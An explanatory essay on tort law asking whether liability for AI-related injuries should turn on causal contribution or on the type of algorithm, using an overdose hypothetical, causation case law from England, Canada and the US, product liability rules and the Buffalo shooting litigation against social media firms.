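# Should Liability for AI Harms Depend on Causal Contribution or on the Kind of Algorithm?

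## What does it mean to base liability on contribution or on technique?

Tort law is the set of rules courts use to decide whether someone who has suffered harm can recover compensation from somebody else. It covers injuries caused by a driver looking at a phone or a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg, and courts now also apply it to injuries in which an AI system played a part. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed most of its principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). English tort law is also largely judge-made. In the European Union each member state has its own tort law, but a directive (a law that member states must write into their own) sets common rules for defective products.

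When an AI system is involved in an injury, a court or legislature could base liability on contribution or on technique. Under the contribution approach, liability depends on whether the system, or someone's conduct in building or using it, materially contributed to the harm, meaning that it played more than a trivial part. Under the technique approach, liability, immunity or the standard of care depends on the kind of algorithm the system runs on.

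Legal scholars disagree about whether AI needs its own liability rules. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) reports that many want such rules because they think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for the existing ones, but argues that AI mostly resembles the products courts already deal with. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) lists some of the proposals, including strict liability for harm from AI, AI-specific insurance, and a legal status for robots, which the European Parliament suggested in 2017 and had dropped by 2020. Kim argues that AI systems only mediate harm, and that the hard part is tracing it back to the conduct of many people.

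### The kinds of system

A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote. Herbosch compares such software to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button because an engineer fixed that response in advance. A spreadsheet formula is rule-based, and so is a table that lists one answer for each input. Rule-based systems can also be elaborate. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis stored the knowledge of many doctors in written form and used it to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

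A learned system, such as a spam filter, gets its behaviour from data. People label a large set of emails as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels well enough. Nobody writes the rule that the finished filter applies, and often nobody can state it.

A generative system is a learned system that produces new text, images or other content. The language models behind chatbots are one example. They train on large amounts of text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and they write by predicting one token after another.

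A recommendation algorithm chooses and orders what a user sees, using either hand-coded rules or patterns learned from data. A feed that lists posts newest first is rule-based. Cernavskis (2025), in *Immunizing the Algorithm Only as Much as It Needs*, points out that hand-coded rules are hard to scale and build in the engineers' guesses about what people want to see, whether or not those guesses are right. Most large online services therefore use learned recommenders.

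These categories are less clear-cut than they look. The European Union had to distinguish AI from other software for its AI Act, which regulates safety and does not itself settle who pays for injuries. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". But the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, count old medical expert systems as AI because they draw inferences from their rules, even though people wrote those rules. The guidelines also exclude some very simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, even where these technically rely on machine learning. So the Act's boundary differs from the one between rule-based and learned systems, and anyone who wants liability to follow technique has to choose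 a boundary too.

### One overdose, three versions

Suppose a patient at a clinic needs 5 milligrams of a drug. The clinic's dosing software recommends 50, a nurse gives 50, and the patient suffers lasting kidney damage.

In version A, the error is in a hand-written table. A programmer typed 50 into a cell that should hold 5, so every patient in that weight band gets the same wrong answer.

In version B the software is a model trained on several years of hospital records, some of which gave doses in the wrong unit. The model's doses are fine for most patients, but for this patient's combination of age, weight and kidney function it outputs 50.

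In version C, the nurse types the patient's details into a chat window, and a language model replies with a fluent paragraph that includes the number 50. The answer might be different if the nurse asked again.

The patient's injury is the same in all three versions, and the recommendation played the same part in it, at least if the nurse would have given whatever dose appeared. The contribution approach therefore treats the three cases alike unless other facts distinguish them. Under the technique approach, the use of a language model in version C could by itself change the legal result.

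### Developer, deployer, user

The developer built the software, the deployer (here the clinic) put it into use on other people, and the user (here the nurse) operated it. Article 3 of the AI Act has similar terms. It defines a "provider", roughly the developer, as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone using a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The patient has none of these roles, does not choose the software, and may not know that it exists.

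The chain is often longer than three. In version C, one company may have trained the language model, while another built the clinic's application on top of it. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* concludes that contracts will usually settle who bears the loss among the businesses in such a chain. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this Legal Statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that sets out how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce published the final version in July 2026. The statement is an opinion, not a judgment, so no court has to follow it.

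The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's summary. Responsibility therefore has to fall on people or companies, or on nobody. The taskforce also thinks that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than makers of general-purpose models, who are mostly less exposed when someone uses their model in an unforeseeable or poorly tested way. That could matter in version C. The distinction depends on what the model is for and who could foresee the use, not on how the model computes its answer. The taskforce's definition of AI, which A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* quotes as "a technology that is autonomous",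 likewise doesn't specify a technique.

### What the patient has to prove

The ordinary claim is negligence, which is about carelessness, and it has four parts. The defendant owed the patient a duty. For a motorist that means reasonable care towards other people on the road; doctors generally owe the stricter standard that prevails in their profession. The defendant breached the duty. The patient suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, which physical injury plainly is, although courts are warier of claims for lost money alone. And the breach caused the damage. In American law this last part is really two requirements: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and it was foreseeable enough that holding the defendant responsible is fair. (The next section takes up the causation tests.)

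Under this test, the damage is the same in all three versions. Causation seems the same too, since the nurse would have given 5 if the screen had shown 5. The breach differs, though in every version the patient needs to find someone who was careless. In version A, somebody mistyped a number and nobody checked the table. In version B, the developer may have failed to clean the records or to test the model on unusual patients. In version C, the clinic may have been careless in letting staff take doses from a general chatbot.

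The nurse may also have been careless in not noticing a tenfold overdose. If so, the clinic will usually have to pay as the nurse's employer, even if its managers did nothing wrong. English law may go further. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* describes a similar example from the taskforce's final statement, in which an NHS Trust buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool hurts a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because it cannot delegate its duty to protect the patient. It can try to recover part of the money from the developer afterwards.

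Under strict liability, a defendant is liable however careful it was. The best-known example is strict product liability. In the usual American version, the patient must still show that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was defective at the time of sale, that the patient was injured, and that the defect was both an actual and a foreseeable cause of the injury. A developer that took every precaution can therefore lose if the dosing software was defective. A later section discusses what makes a design defective. Other kinds of strict liability don't require a defect. Someone who uses explosives for blasting is typically liable for the damage even if the explosives weren't faulty, because courts class blasting as abnormally dangerous.

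Whether the patient can claim under product liability depends partly on jurisdiction. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, whether it runs on the clinic's own computers or in the cloud, but information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not. A dosing table in an electronic textbook therefore seems to be information, while the same table inside a program that computes a dose is part of a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In England, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably reaches AI mainly where it is built into a physical object, so a patient harmed by stand-alone dosing software would likely need to prove fault. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing this.

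### How an immunity cuts in

All of this assumes that the court reaches duty, breach and the rest, but an immunity can end the case first. An immunity is a legal protection that defeats a claim whatever the defendant did, and a judge can often apply it before anyone has gathered evidence about carelessness or cause.

The important one here is Section 230, the 1996 American statute under which online services are not treated as the publisher or speaker of content that others provide. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that this protection does not extend to information a company has itself developed. It therefore fits the clinic badly, because in version A the developer wrote the table. But if the patient had taken the drug at home after reading "50 milligrams" in a stranger's post that a social media feed had placed at the top of the screen, the platform could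 invoke Section 230. If the judge agreed, the case against the platform would end without anyone deciding whether the feed had contributed to the overdose. Later sections cover when platforms lose this protection.

Section 230's protection is usually called "immunity", but the word is slightly loose. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in litigation that involves thousands of lawsuits over young people's use of social media. It held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability" (opinion on FindLaw) and does not protect a company from being sued. Government officials can appeal at once when a trial judge refuses them qualified immunity, but a platform in the Ninth Circuit that fails to get a claim dismissed under Section 230 now generally has to keep litigating and appeal later. The digital-rights group EFF thinks the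 ruling contradicts the statute's text and the court's earlier decisions. Platforms can still use Section 230 to get a claim dismissed at the start of a case.

### Four jobs for technique, two claims about contribution

People who say that the kind of algorithm should matter may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that liability itself should depend on the technique. A legislature could make developers pay for harm from learned systems but not from rule-based ones, so that the patient in version B recovers damages and the patient in version A does not. It could also do the opposite.

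The question may be about immunity from liability. Cernavskis argues that American courts have wrongly treated "the algorithm" as a single thing and should examine each algorithm separately. One recommendation tool on a platform could then lose Section 230 protection while another on the same platform kept it.

People who base liability on technique may mean that the technique should determine the standard of liability. Version A could remain a negligence case while version C fell under strict liability. One proposal Herbosch cites would treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting.

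Or they may only be concerned with proof. In version A, an expert can open the table and point to the wrong cell. Version B has no such cell, and it may be very hard to show why the model produced 50, or what it would have produced if the developer had been more careful. The EU Directive eases the burden of proof in cases like this. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but where that is excessively difficult, a court may accept proof that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. This rule can apply to any technology where proof is that difficult, and one stated aim of the Directive is to give claimants the same protection "irrespective of the technology involved".

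That last example shows how technique can affect a result without being a legal category. Opacity can help a claimant without any rule in the Directive mentioning neural networks. Similarly, a negligence court might expect more testing of the model in version B than of the table in version A, because a reasonable developer would test the model more. A supporter of the contribution approach can accept all of this. The two approaches disagree about whether the kind of algorithm should itself affect liability once the court has considered what the system did and how carefully people built and used it.

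The contribution approach also contains two claims. The first is that contribution is necessary for liability. Suppose that in version B the nurse had already drawn up 50 milligrams from memory and never looked at the screen. The model still made its mistake, but it played no part in the injury, so on this claim its developer should owe the patient nothing. The second claim is that contribution is sufficient for liability. Suppose the software had recommended 5 milligrams, which was correct given everything known at the time, but the patient reacted badly to the drug because of a rare condition that no test would have revealed. The software contributed to that injury, since the nurse followed its recommendation. If contribution is enough, the developer must pay. Someone who accepts only the first claim will also require something else for liability, such as a careless act or a defect, and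 must then decide whether the kind of algorithm should help establish it. Later sections test both claims and each of the four jobs for technique.

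## When does the law treat something as a cause of a harm?

Courts developed tests for whether something contributed to a harm long before anyone sued over software, mostly in cases about fires, factory dust, hunting accidents and asbestos. They ordinarily use one test, but they have a few others for cases where it would deny an injured person compensation for a reason that judges find hard to defend.

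### But for the carelessness

The ordinary test is but-for causation. Chief Justice McLachlin stated it in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Clements v. Clements* (2012), in terms that English and American judges would also accept. The injured person must show, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's negligence. Suppose a driver is reading a text message when a child runs out from between parked cars, so close that even an attentive driver would have hit the child. The driver was careless, but the claim fails because the carelessness made no difference to the outcome.

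McLachlin's reason is that negligence law corrects a wrong between two particular people, the one who did the harm and the one who suffered it. A careless person therefore owes compensation only to the people their carelessness hurt and, in the words of an older English judgment that McLachlin quoted, is "not a wrongdoer at large".

Proof of causation doesn't have to be scientific. In *Snell v. Farrell* (1990), a patient lost the sight of her right eye after cataract surgery, and neither expert witness could say what had destroyed the optic nerve or when. The Supreme Court of Canada still upheld her award. A judge may use common sense to infer the cause from the circumstances, especially if the defendant offers no evidence to the contrary.

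The patient given the tenfold overdose must prove two causal links. The first, that the number on the screen caused the injury, is the same in all three versions. The second, that somebody's carelessness caused that number, is much harder to prove for the model in version B than for the mistyped table in version A. The legal question is still the same, and a later section covers the proof.

An injury can have many but-for causes. If the nurse should have noticed the error, the nurse's carelessness and the developer's are both causes of the kidney damage. The patient can usually claim the whole loss from either, and the defendants then divide it between themselves.

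### Two causes, each enough alone

Now suppose a doctor had independently written 50 on the patient's chart. The nurse sees 50 on both the chart and the screen, and would have trusted either one alone. If either had been right, the patient would still have received 50 because of the other. Each careless mistake would have been a but-for cause on its own, but together neither is, so under the ordinary test the patient recovers nothing from anyone.

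American courts faced this problem in fire cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a locomotive set a fire in a Minnesota bog. Weeks later that fire merged with others and burned the claimant's property, which the other fires might have destroyed anyway. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

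The modern version of this rule is in section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, publishes Restatements to summarise and tidy up the case law. Courts often follow them but don't have to. Under the but-for test in section 26, conduct is a factual cause when "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct". Section 27 adds that if several acts occur, and each alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause. So the software's error and the doctor's error are both causes of the overdose.

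Legal theorists have tried to cover both sections by defining a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The wrong number on the screen qualifies because it was sufficient together with a nurse who trusted it and a full syringe, and the other conditions would not have been sufficient without it. Kim notes that courts have rarely used this idea, although scholars have debated it for decades.

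### Substantial factor

Earlier Restatements extended Minnesota's phrase "substantial factor" beyond the problem it was meant to solve and made it the general test of cause. Some American courts still use it. California's standard jury instruction, CACI 430, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be "more than a remote or trivial factor" but need not be the only cause.

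California chose this wording partly because jurors misunderstood the alternative. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a boy who could not swim drowned on an outing with another family. The jury found the other family's parents negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The California Supreme Court thought jurors had probably taken "proximate" to mean nearest in time or place, and told trial judges to stop using that instruction.

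CACI 430 has an optional last sentence, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. With that sentence, the instruction is equivalent to the but-for test. Judges leave it out when two causes were each sufficient to cause the harm.

The third Restatement dropped the phrase "substantial factor". The phrase was useful only for cases like the merging fires, which section 27 now covers directly. In other cases, some courts treated it as a softer test that let claimants win without showing that the defendant's conduct had made any difference. Others treated it as an extra hurdle, and let off defendants whose carelessness was a but-for cause but looked small beside somebody else's. It also encouraged juries to confuse whether conduct caused a harm with whether the harm was foreseeable enough to be the defendant's responsibility. The highest court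 of Massachusetts agreed in *Doull v. Foster* (2021) and went back to but-for in most negligence cases, though it did not decide whether to do so for toxic exposure.

A system's technique could influence a verdict most easily under the substantial-factor test, even without a rule that makes technique relevant. A juror deciding whether a contribution was "substantial" might well give a fluent chatbot more weight than a lookup table, even if a nurse followed both in the same way.

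### Dust from two sources

English law treats harms that build up differently. The leading case is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. Wardlaw was a steel dresser who developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, after years of breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from a pneumatic hammer, and the employer was not at fault for that dust because nobody knew a practical way to extract it. The rest came from swing grinders, and the employer should have extracted it.

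Wardlaw might have lost if the court had asked which source of dust was the more probable cause of his disease. Lord Reid thought that was the wrong question, since the disease came from all the dust together. It was enough that the grinders had supplied "a quota of silica dust which was not negligible". Lawyers call this material contribution to harm. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016), the Court of Appeal explained that pneumoconiosis gets worse with every additional dose of dust, so dust from the grinders must have done part of the damage.

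In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board*, the Privy Council (a London court that hears appeals from some overseas territories and Commonwealth countries) held that events can each contribute materially to an outcome even if they happen one after another, according to a case report in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. A hospital's negligent delay had allowed existing sepsis to get worse.

### Raising the risk

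The next step was harder for judges to justify. James McGhee cleaned out hot, dusty brick kilns for an employer that provided nowhere to wash, so he cycled home covered in sweat and grime and developed dermatitis. The employer was at fault for the lack of washing facilities but not for the dust at work. Doctors could not say whether dermatitis comes from many small abrasions adding up or from a single one. If abrasions added up, *Bonnington* would have settled the case.

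In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a House of Lords case, Lord Reid held the employer liable because cycling home unwashed had materially increased the employee's risk of injury, although "just how the cause operates is uncertain". He saw no substantial difference between increasing the risk of an injury and contributing to it.

Thirty years later, in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords considered claims concerning workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after breathing the fibres at several employers. A single fibre may be enough to start the disease, and nobody can tell which employer it came from, so each employer could say that it probably came from one of the others. The Lords decided that a worker could succeed by proving that an employer had materially increased the risk, because otherwise people who had certainly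 been wronged would have no remedy.

In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords then limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that result within months in the Compensation Act 2006, but only for mesothelioma.

In *Heneghan*, the damages depended on whether employers had contributed to a cancer or only increased the risk of it. James Heneghan died of lung cancer after asbestos exposure at many workplaces, and his family sued six former employers that together accounted for 35.2% of the exposure. Each employer would have owed the full £175,000 if it had contributed to the cancer itself. The Court of Appeal instead treated each as having only increased the risk, so the family got £61,600. Silica damages the lungs as it builds up, but lung cancer begins with a series of random mutations, and no evidence connected any one employer's fibres with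 any of them. The judges also rejected Lord Reid's suggestion that increasing a risk and contributing to an injury are much the same thing, because *Fairchild* would then not have needed a special rule.

The special rule can make an employer liable for a small increase in risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an office worker at a factory that made steel drums breathed small amounts of asbestos both there and in the general air of her town. Her employer had raised her risk of mesothelioma by only 18%, but the UK Supreme Court still held it liable, and it owed full damages under the 2006 Act.

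American courts have a related rule for cases where nobody can identify the manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES recover damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks this market share liability would suit AI because a few companies dominate the industry with similar models, and some harms may only show up years later. But most courts have limited the rule to DES, where every company sold the same compound. Two language models can give different doses for the same patient, which weakens the analogy.

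### Canada draws the line

In *Clements* itself, a husband was riding a motorcycle with his wife behind him. The bike was about 100 pounds overloaded and he was going at least 120 km/h in a 100 zone. A nail fell out of the rear tyre, the tyre deflated and the bike crashed, leaving his wife with a severe brain injury. His expert testified that the crash would have happened even at a proper speed and weight. The trial judge disbelieved the expert, but thought that the limits of accident reconstruction made but-for causation impossible to prove, so he applied the material contribution test instead and found the husband liable.

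The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly demanded scientific reconstruction when common-sense inference was enough, and had wrongly relaxed the test in a case with one defendant. McLachlin feared that if claimants could switch tests whenever proof was difficult, defendants would pay for injuries they had not caused. Two judges dissented because they saw no reason for a second trial.

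McLachlin allowed the relaxed test only where several people were negligent, the claimant would have escaped injury but for their combined negligence, and each can blame the others. Her model was *Cook v. Lewis* (1951), in which two hunters fired at almost the same moment and one of them hit Lewis. Nobody could tell which, and the court held both liable. A patient could be in that position if two carelessly built dosing tools were running on the ward and one of them certainly produced the 50, but no record shows which. If the alternative explanation is a rare illness that is nobody's fault, the patient must still prove but-for causation. By 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada had never decided a case on material contribution to risk. *The Rise and Fall of Plaintiff-Friendly Causation*, which reviews lower-court decisions from the next three years, concludes that *Clements* turned Canadian law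 back in defendants' favour.

### Counting overdoses

Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what happened to one patient, but the overall rates of harm are known. Suppose the clinic kept no record of what the software recommended. Before it installed the software, 4 in every 1,000 patients received an overdose. Now 7 in every 1,000 do, and the two groups of patients are otherwise alike.

The relative risk is the rate with the tool divided by the rate without it, here 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75. The excess share is the fraction of overdoses over and above the old rate:

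excess share = (rate with tool − rate without) ÷ rate with tool = 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

The excess share for this clinic is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. If a court treats that share as the probability that the tool caused a given patient's overdose, all seven patients fall short of the balance of probabilities and lose, although the tool caused three of the overdoses. If the overdose rate were 10 per 1,000, the share would be 60% and all ten patients would win, including the four who would have had an overdose anyway.

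| Overdoses per 1,000 with the tool (4 without) | Relative risk | Excess share | Who proves cause from the statistics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.75 | 43% | Nobody |
| 8 | 2.0 | 50% | Nobody |
| 10 | 2.5 | 60% | All ten |

The share passes one half exactly when the relative risk passes two, and a well-known rule in American toxic-injury cases is based on this. Families whose children were born with limb defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held that the families had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, since such defects also occur without it. The Texas Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case, and also required evidence that the claimant resembled the people in the studies. Not every state accepts the threshold. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992),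 the New Jersey Supreme Court treated a relative risk of two as one piece of evidence, which an expert could supplement by ruling out other causes in the particular patient.

English judges use the same arithmetic under the name "doubles the risk". In *Heneghan*, everyone agreed that asbestos had caused the cancer, because Heneghan's total exposure had raised his risk more than fivefold. The method could not show which employer was responsible, since none of the six had doubled the risk alone. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips doubted whether the test should be used for mesothelioma at all.

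Statisticians have a more basic objection, which Greenland (1999) set out in *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose*. The excess share measures only the net change in harm, so it need not equal the probability of causation. Suppose the dosing tool also prevents some errors, as a useful tool should, and it saves one of the four patients per 1,000 who would have had an overdose without it. The totals are still 4 before and 7 after, but three of the seven overdoses would have happened anyway and the tool caused the other four. The probability that it caused a given overdose is then 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, and every patient who had one should win. If the tool prevented all four of the old overdoses, it caused all seven of the new ones. The statistics are compatible with any probability from 43% to 100%, and the courts' rule uses the lowest.

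A similar thing happens when an exposure brings an illness forward. If asbestos gives a worker cancer at 55 that would otherwise have come at 75, the number of lifetime cancers doesn't change, but the asbestos plainly harmed him. So a relative risk above two is good evidence of causation if the groups compared are alike, but a relative risk below two is much weaker evidence against causation than the rule implies.

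Averages also hide differences between patients. Suppose the model in version B goes wrong only for people with weak kidneys, so that overdoses rise from 1 to 4 in that group and stay at 3 in everyone else. The share is then 75% for a patient with weak kidneys and zero for the rest. Evidence about how the model behaves can decide this case, but evidence about a hand-written table with a bad row would do the same.

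In a negligence case, the but-for test removes the defendant's carelessness, but not necessarily the whole tool. If a properly tested version would have cut overdoses to 2 per 1,000, the careless testing accounts for 5 of the 7, or 71%. If a properly tested version would still have produced 6, the careless testing accounts for only 1.

One solution is to stop treating causation as all or nothing. Kim describes proportional liability, under which each of the seven patients would receive 43% of their loss, and the developer would pay for three overdoses' worth of harm, the net amount it added. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court clarifies causation principles in negligence cases* notes that the Canadian judges in *Clements* expressly left open cases like this, namely mass toxic claims in which statistics show that a defendant injured some members of a group but nobody can tell which.

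### Does it matter how the thing works?

In these cases, judges look at the mechanism of the injury. *Bonnington* and *Heneghan* were decided differently because silica accumulates, while cancer starts with chance mutations. Liability in *Bonnington* did not depend on how a swing grinder works. In the overdose case, if the drug damages kidneys a little with each excess milligram, a tool that supplied part of the excess over several weeks would have contributed to the harm as the dust did. If one large dose does all the damage, the court would have to find out where that dose came from. Either way, it would make no difference whether the dose figure came from a table or a neural network.

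The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached much the same conclusion for English law in its July 2026 statement. According to *FutureProof* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, the taskforce thinks that the but-for test can in principle apply to AI, and that in many cases the system's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. It accepts that opacity can make it hard to establish why a system produced a given output, and expects experts to help by running experiments, such as changing the prompts and seeing how the output changes. It regards these difficulties as "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, 2026).

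The final text also has a new discussion of material contribution to harm, which the consultation draft lacked. The taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why courts could not use it for AI, and takes the same view of the *Fairchild* rule. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law*, describe its example. Two waste plants, one run entirely by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. The taskforce treats them alike. (Taken literally, the example doesn't need a special rule. If the river crosses the threshold only because of both discharges, each is a but-for cause. The rule starts to matter with a third plant, when any two would have been enough.)

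*Fairchild* may help AI claimants less than this suggests. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went nearly blind after doctors negligently gave too much oxygen, but four other conditions the baby had could also have caused the damage. The House of Lords refused to treat the extra risk from the oxygen as enough to prove causation. In *Heneghan*, the Court of Appeal applied the *Fairchild* rule partly because every defendant had exposed the victim to the same agent, asbestos. A patient who cannot tell whether faulty software or an undiagnosed illness damaged her kidneys looks more like the baby in *Wilsher*. Courts have decided few claims about AI harm, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, so there is little case law to settle the point.

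Lior and Kim both reject the view, held by some commentators, that AI breaks the existing tests for causation. Lior reports the argument that judges designed these tests for human conduct, so they may not work when software makes harmful decisions that its own makers cannot explain. Lior responds that tort law has absorbed factories, cars and the internet without starting again, and complains that scholars of AI liability have mostly avoided causation. Kim's objection is technical. If a system really acted by itself, there would be no causal link between people and the harm, but a model's output depends on its data, its training objective and the setting in which people use it, and people chose all of those. Because so many people contribute to those choices, Kim considers AI injuries good candidates for the existing rules on multiple and uncertain causes.

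The European Commission came closest to making the law of causation depend on the kind of algorithm. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, which is the link the patient in version B has so much trouble proving. The presumption would have applied only to AI systems, so it would not have helped a claimant whose case involved conventional software that was just as hard to understand. The EU has since dropped the proposal.

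## What if someone else's choice comes between the system and the harm?

But-for causation can make almost anyone responsible. If the programmer who typed 50 into the dosing table is a cause of the patient's kidney damage, so are the manager who hired that programmer and the friend who recommended the clinic. Even the friend's contribution can't be dismissed as trivial, because without it the patient would have been somewhere else that day. The contribution approach therefore needs another limit. The main one in tort law is proximate cause, which confines liability to harms that are a foreseeable enough result of the defendant's conduct. This limit matters a great deal in cases about chatbots and social media, because the system's output usually leads to injury through a choice that a person makes.

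### Harm within the risk

Section 29 of the third Restatement limits a defendant's liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because it might go off. The broken toe didn't result from that risk, so the hunter isn't liable for it, even though it wouldn't have happened if he had kept the gun.

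A superseding cause is a later act so independent or extraordinary that it ends the earlier party's liability. English lawyers call it a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act). A third person's carelessness, or even crime, does not automatically qualify. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor had put a flimsy barrier around a roadworks excavation. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed through the barrier and hit a worker, who was badly burned by boiling enamel. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against the contractor because a proper barrier should prevent cars from entering the site. In *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), the same court held the city liable after a speeding driver hit a boy on a bicycle, because the city knew that drivers raced along that road and had not properly studied how to slow them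 down.

Suppose a burglar breaks into the clinic, reads the 50 on a screen and uses that dose to poison an enemy. Without the software's error he wouldn't have known how much to use, so the error is a but-for cause. But careless dosing software is dangerous because it might mislead people who are trying to treat patients, and the developer would have a good argument that the murder falls outside that risk.

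American courts normally leave proximate cause to the jury. A judge can end the case on that ground only if no reasonable jury could find the later act foreseeable. The most important recent case on the subject centred on this division between judge and jury.

### The Buffalo supermarket shooting

On 14 May 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, where he killed ten Black people and wounded three others. He had planned the attack for months and believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that non-white people are deliberately replacing white populations. He pleaded guilty to the state murder charges and is serving a life sentence. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that Gendron told a court he "believed what I read online and acted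 out of hate".

Survivors and victims' relatives sued several social media companies in four cases known together as *Patterson v. Meta Platforms*. They alleged that recommendation algorithms had fed Gendron a steady stream of racist and violent posts. They also alleged that the platforms were addictive regardless of their content, because of features such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and night-time notifications. This addiction, they said, isolated him and left him open to radicalisation. They conceded that 4chan, Discord, Twitch and Snap did not use content-recommendation algorithms, and pointed instead to rewards such as badges, trophies and "streaks".

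The trial judge let the claims go ahead, but an intermediate appeals court reversed by three votes to two in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), mainly because of Section 230, which a later section covers. The majority added that a claim about addiction alone would fail on causation, because Gendron's crimes were unforeseeable and broke the chain of causation. In its view, the families could not plausibly allege that he would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos".

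The families had conceded that Section 230 barred them from holding the platforms liable merely because other people's racist posts had motivated Gendron, so they needed a claim about design that did not depend on content. But a claim that relied less on racist content was harder to connect to a racist massacre. Justice Nowak, dissenting, thought the connection strong enough to put before a jury, and quoted Gendron's description of himself as "a literal addict to my phone".

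The Court of Appeals dismissed the claims on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes an unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion. The majority held that, even if everything in the complaints was true, the attack was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google and YouTube) and Reddit designed and ran their platforms, and that Gendron's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". It decided those claims without relying on Section 230. It upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan on Section 230 grounds, because the families had never specified which features of those services were addictive.

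In a footnote, the majority limited its causation holding to "the unusual facts of this case", in which the addictive features had allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. Goldman thinks the majority added the footnote to win the vote of Judge Caitlin Halligan, who wrote separately. Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the families had adequately alleged wrongful design of addictive products, so four of the seven judges accepted this part of the claim. It therefore failed against the main defendants only because of what Gendron did next.

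Halligan gave several reasons for ending the case there. Gendron had planned the killings painstakingly, and they were extraordinarily violent. She knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. If a correlation between social media use and a harmful act were enough, companies could be liable for almost anything their users did. The families themselves accepted that racist content was a necessary part of the causal chain.

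Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let the claims against the main defendants continue. Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) reports her view that juries should decide whether mass shootings are now common enough to have put the companies on notice. Her point has some force, because a harm can be foreseeable without being likely. The contractor in *Derdiarian* lost even though few drivers have seizures beside roadworks.

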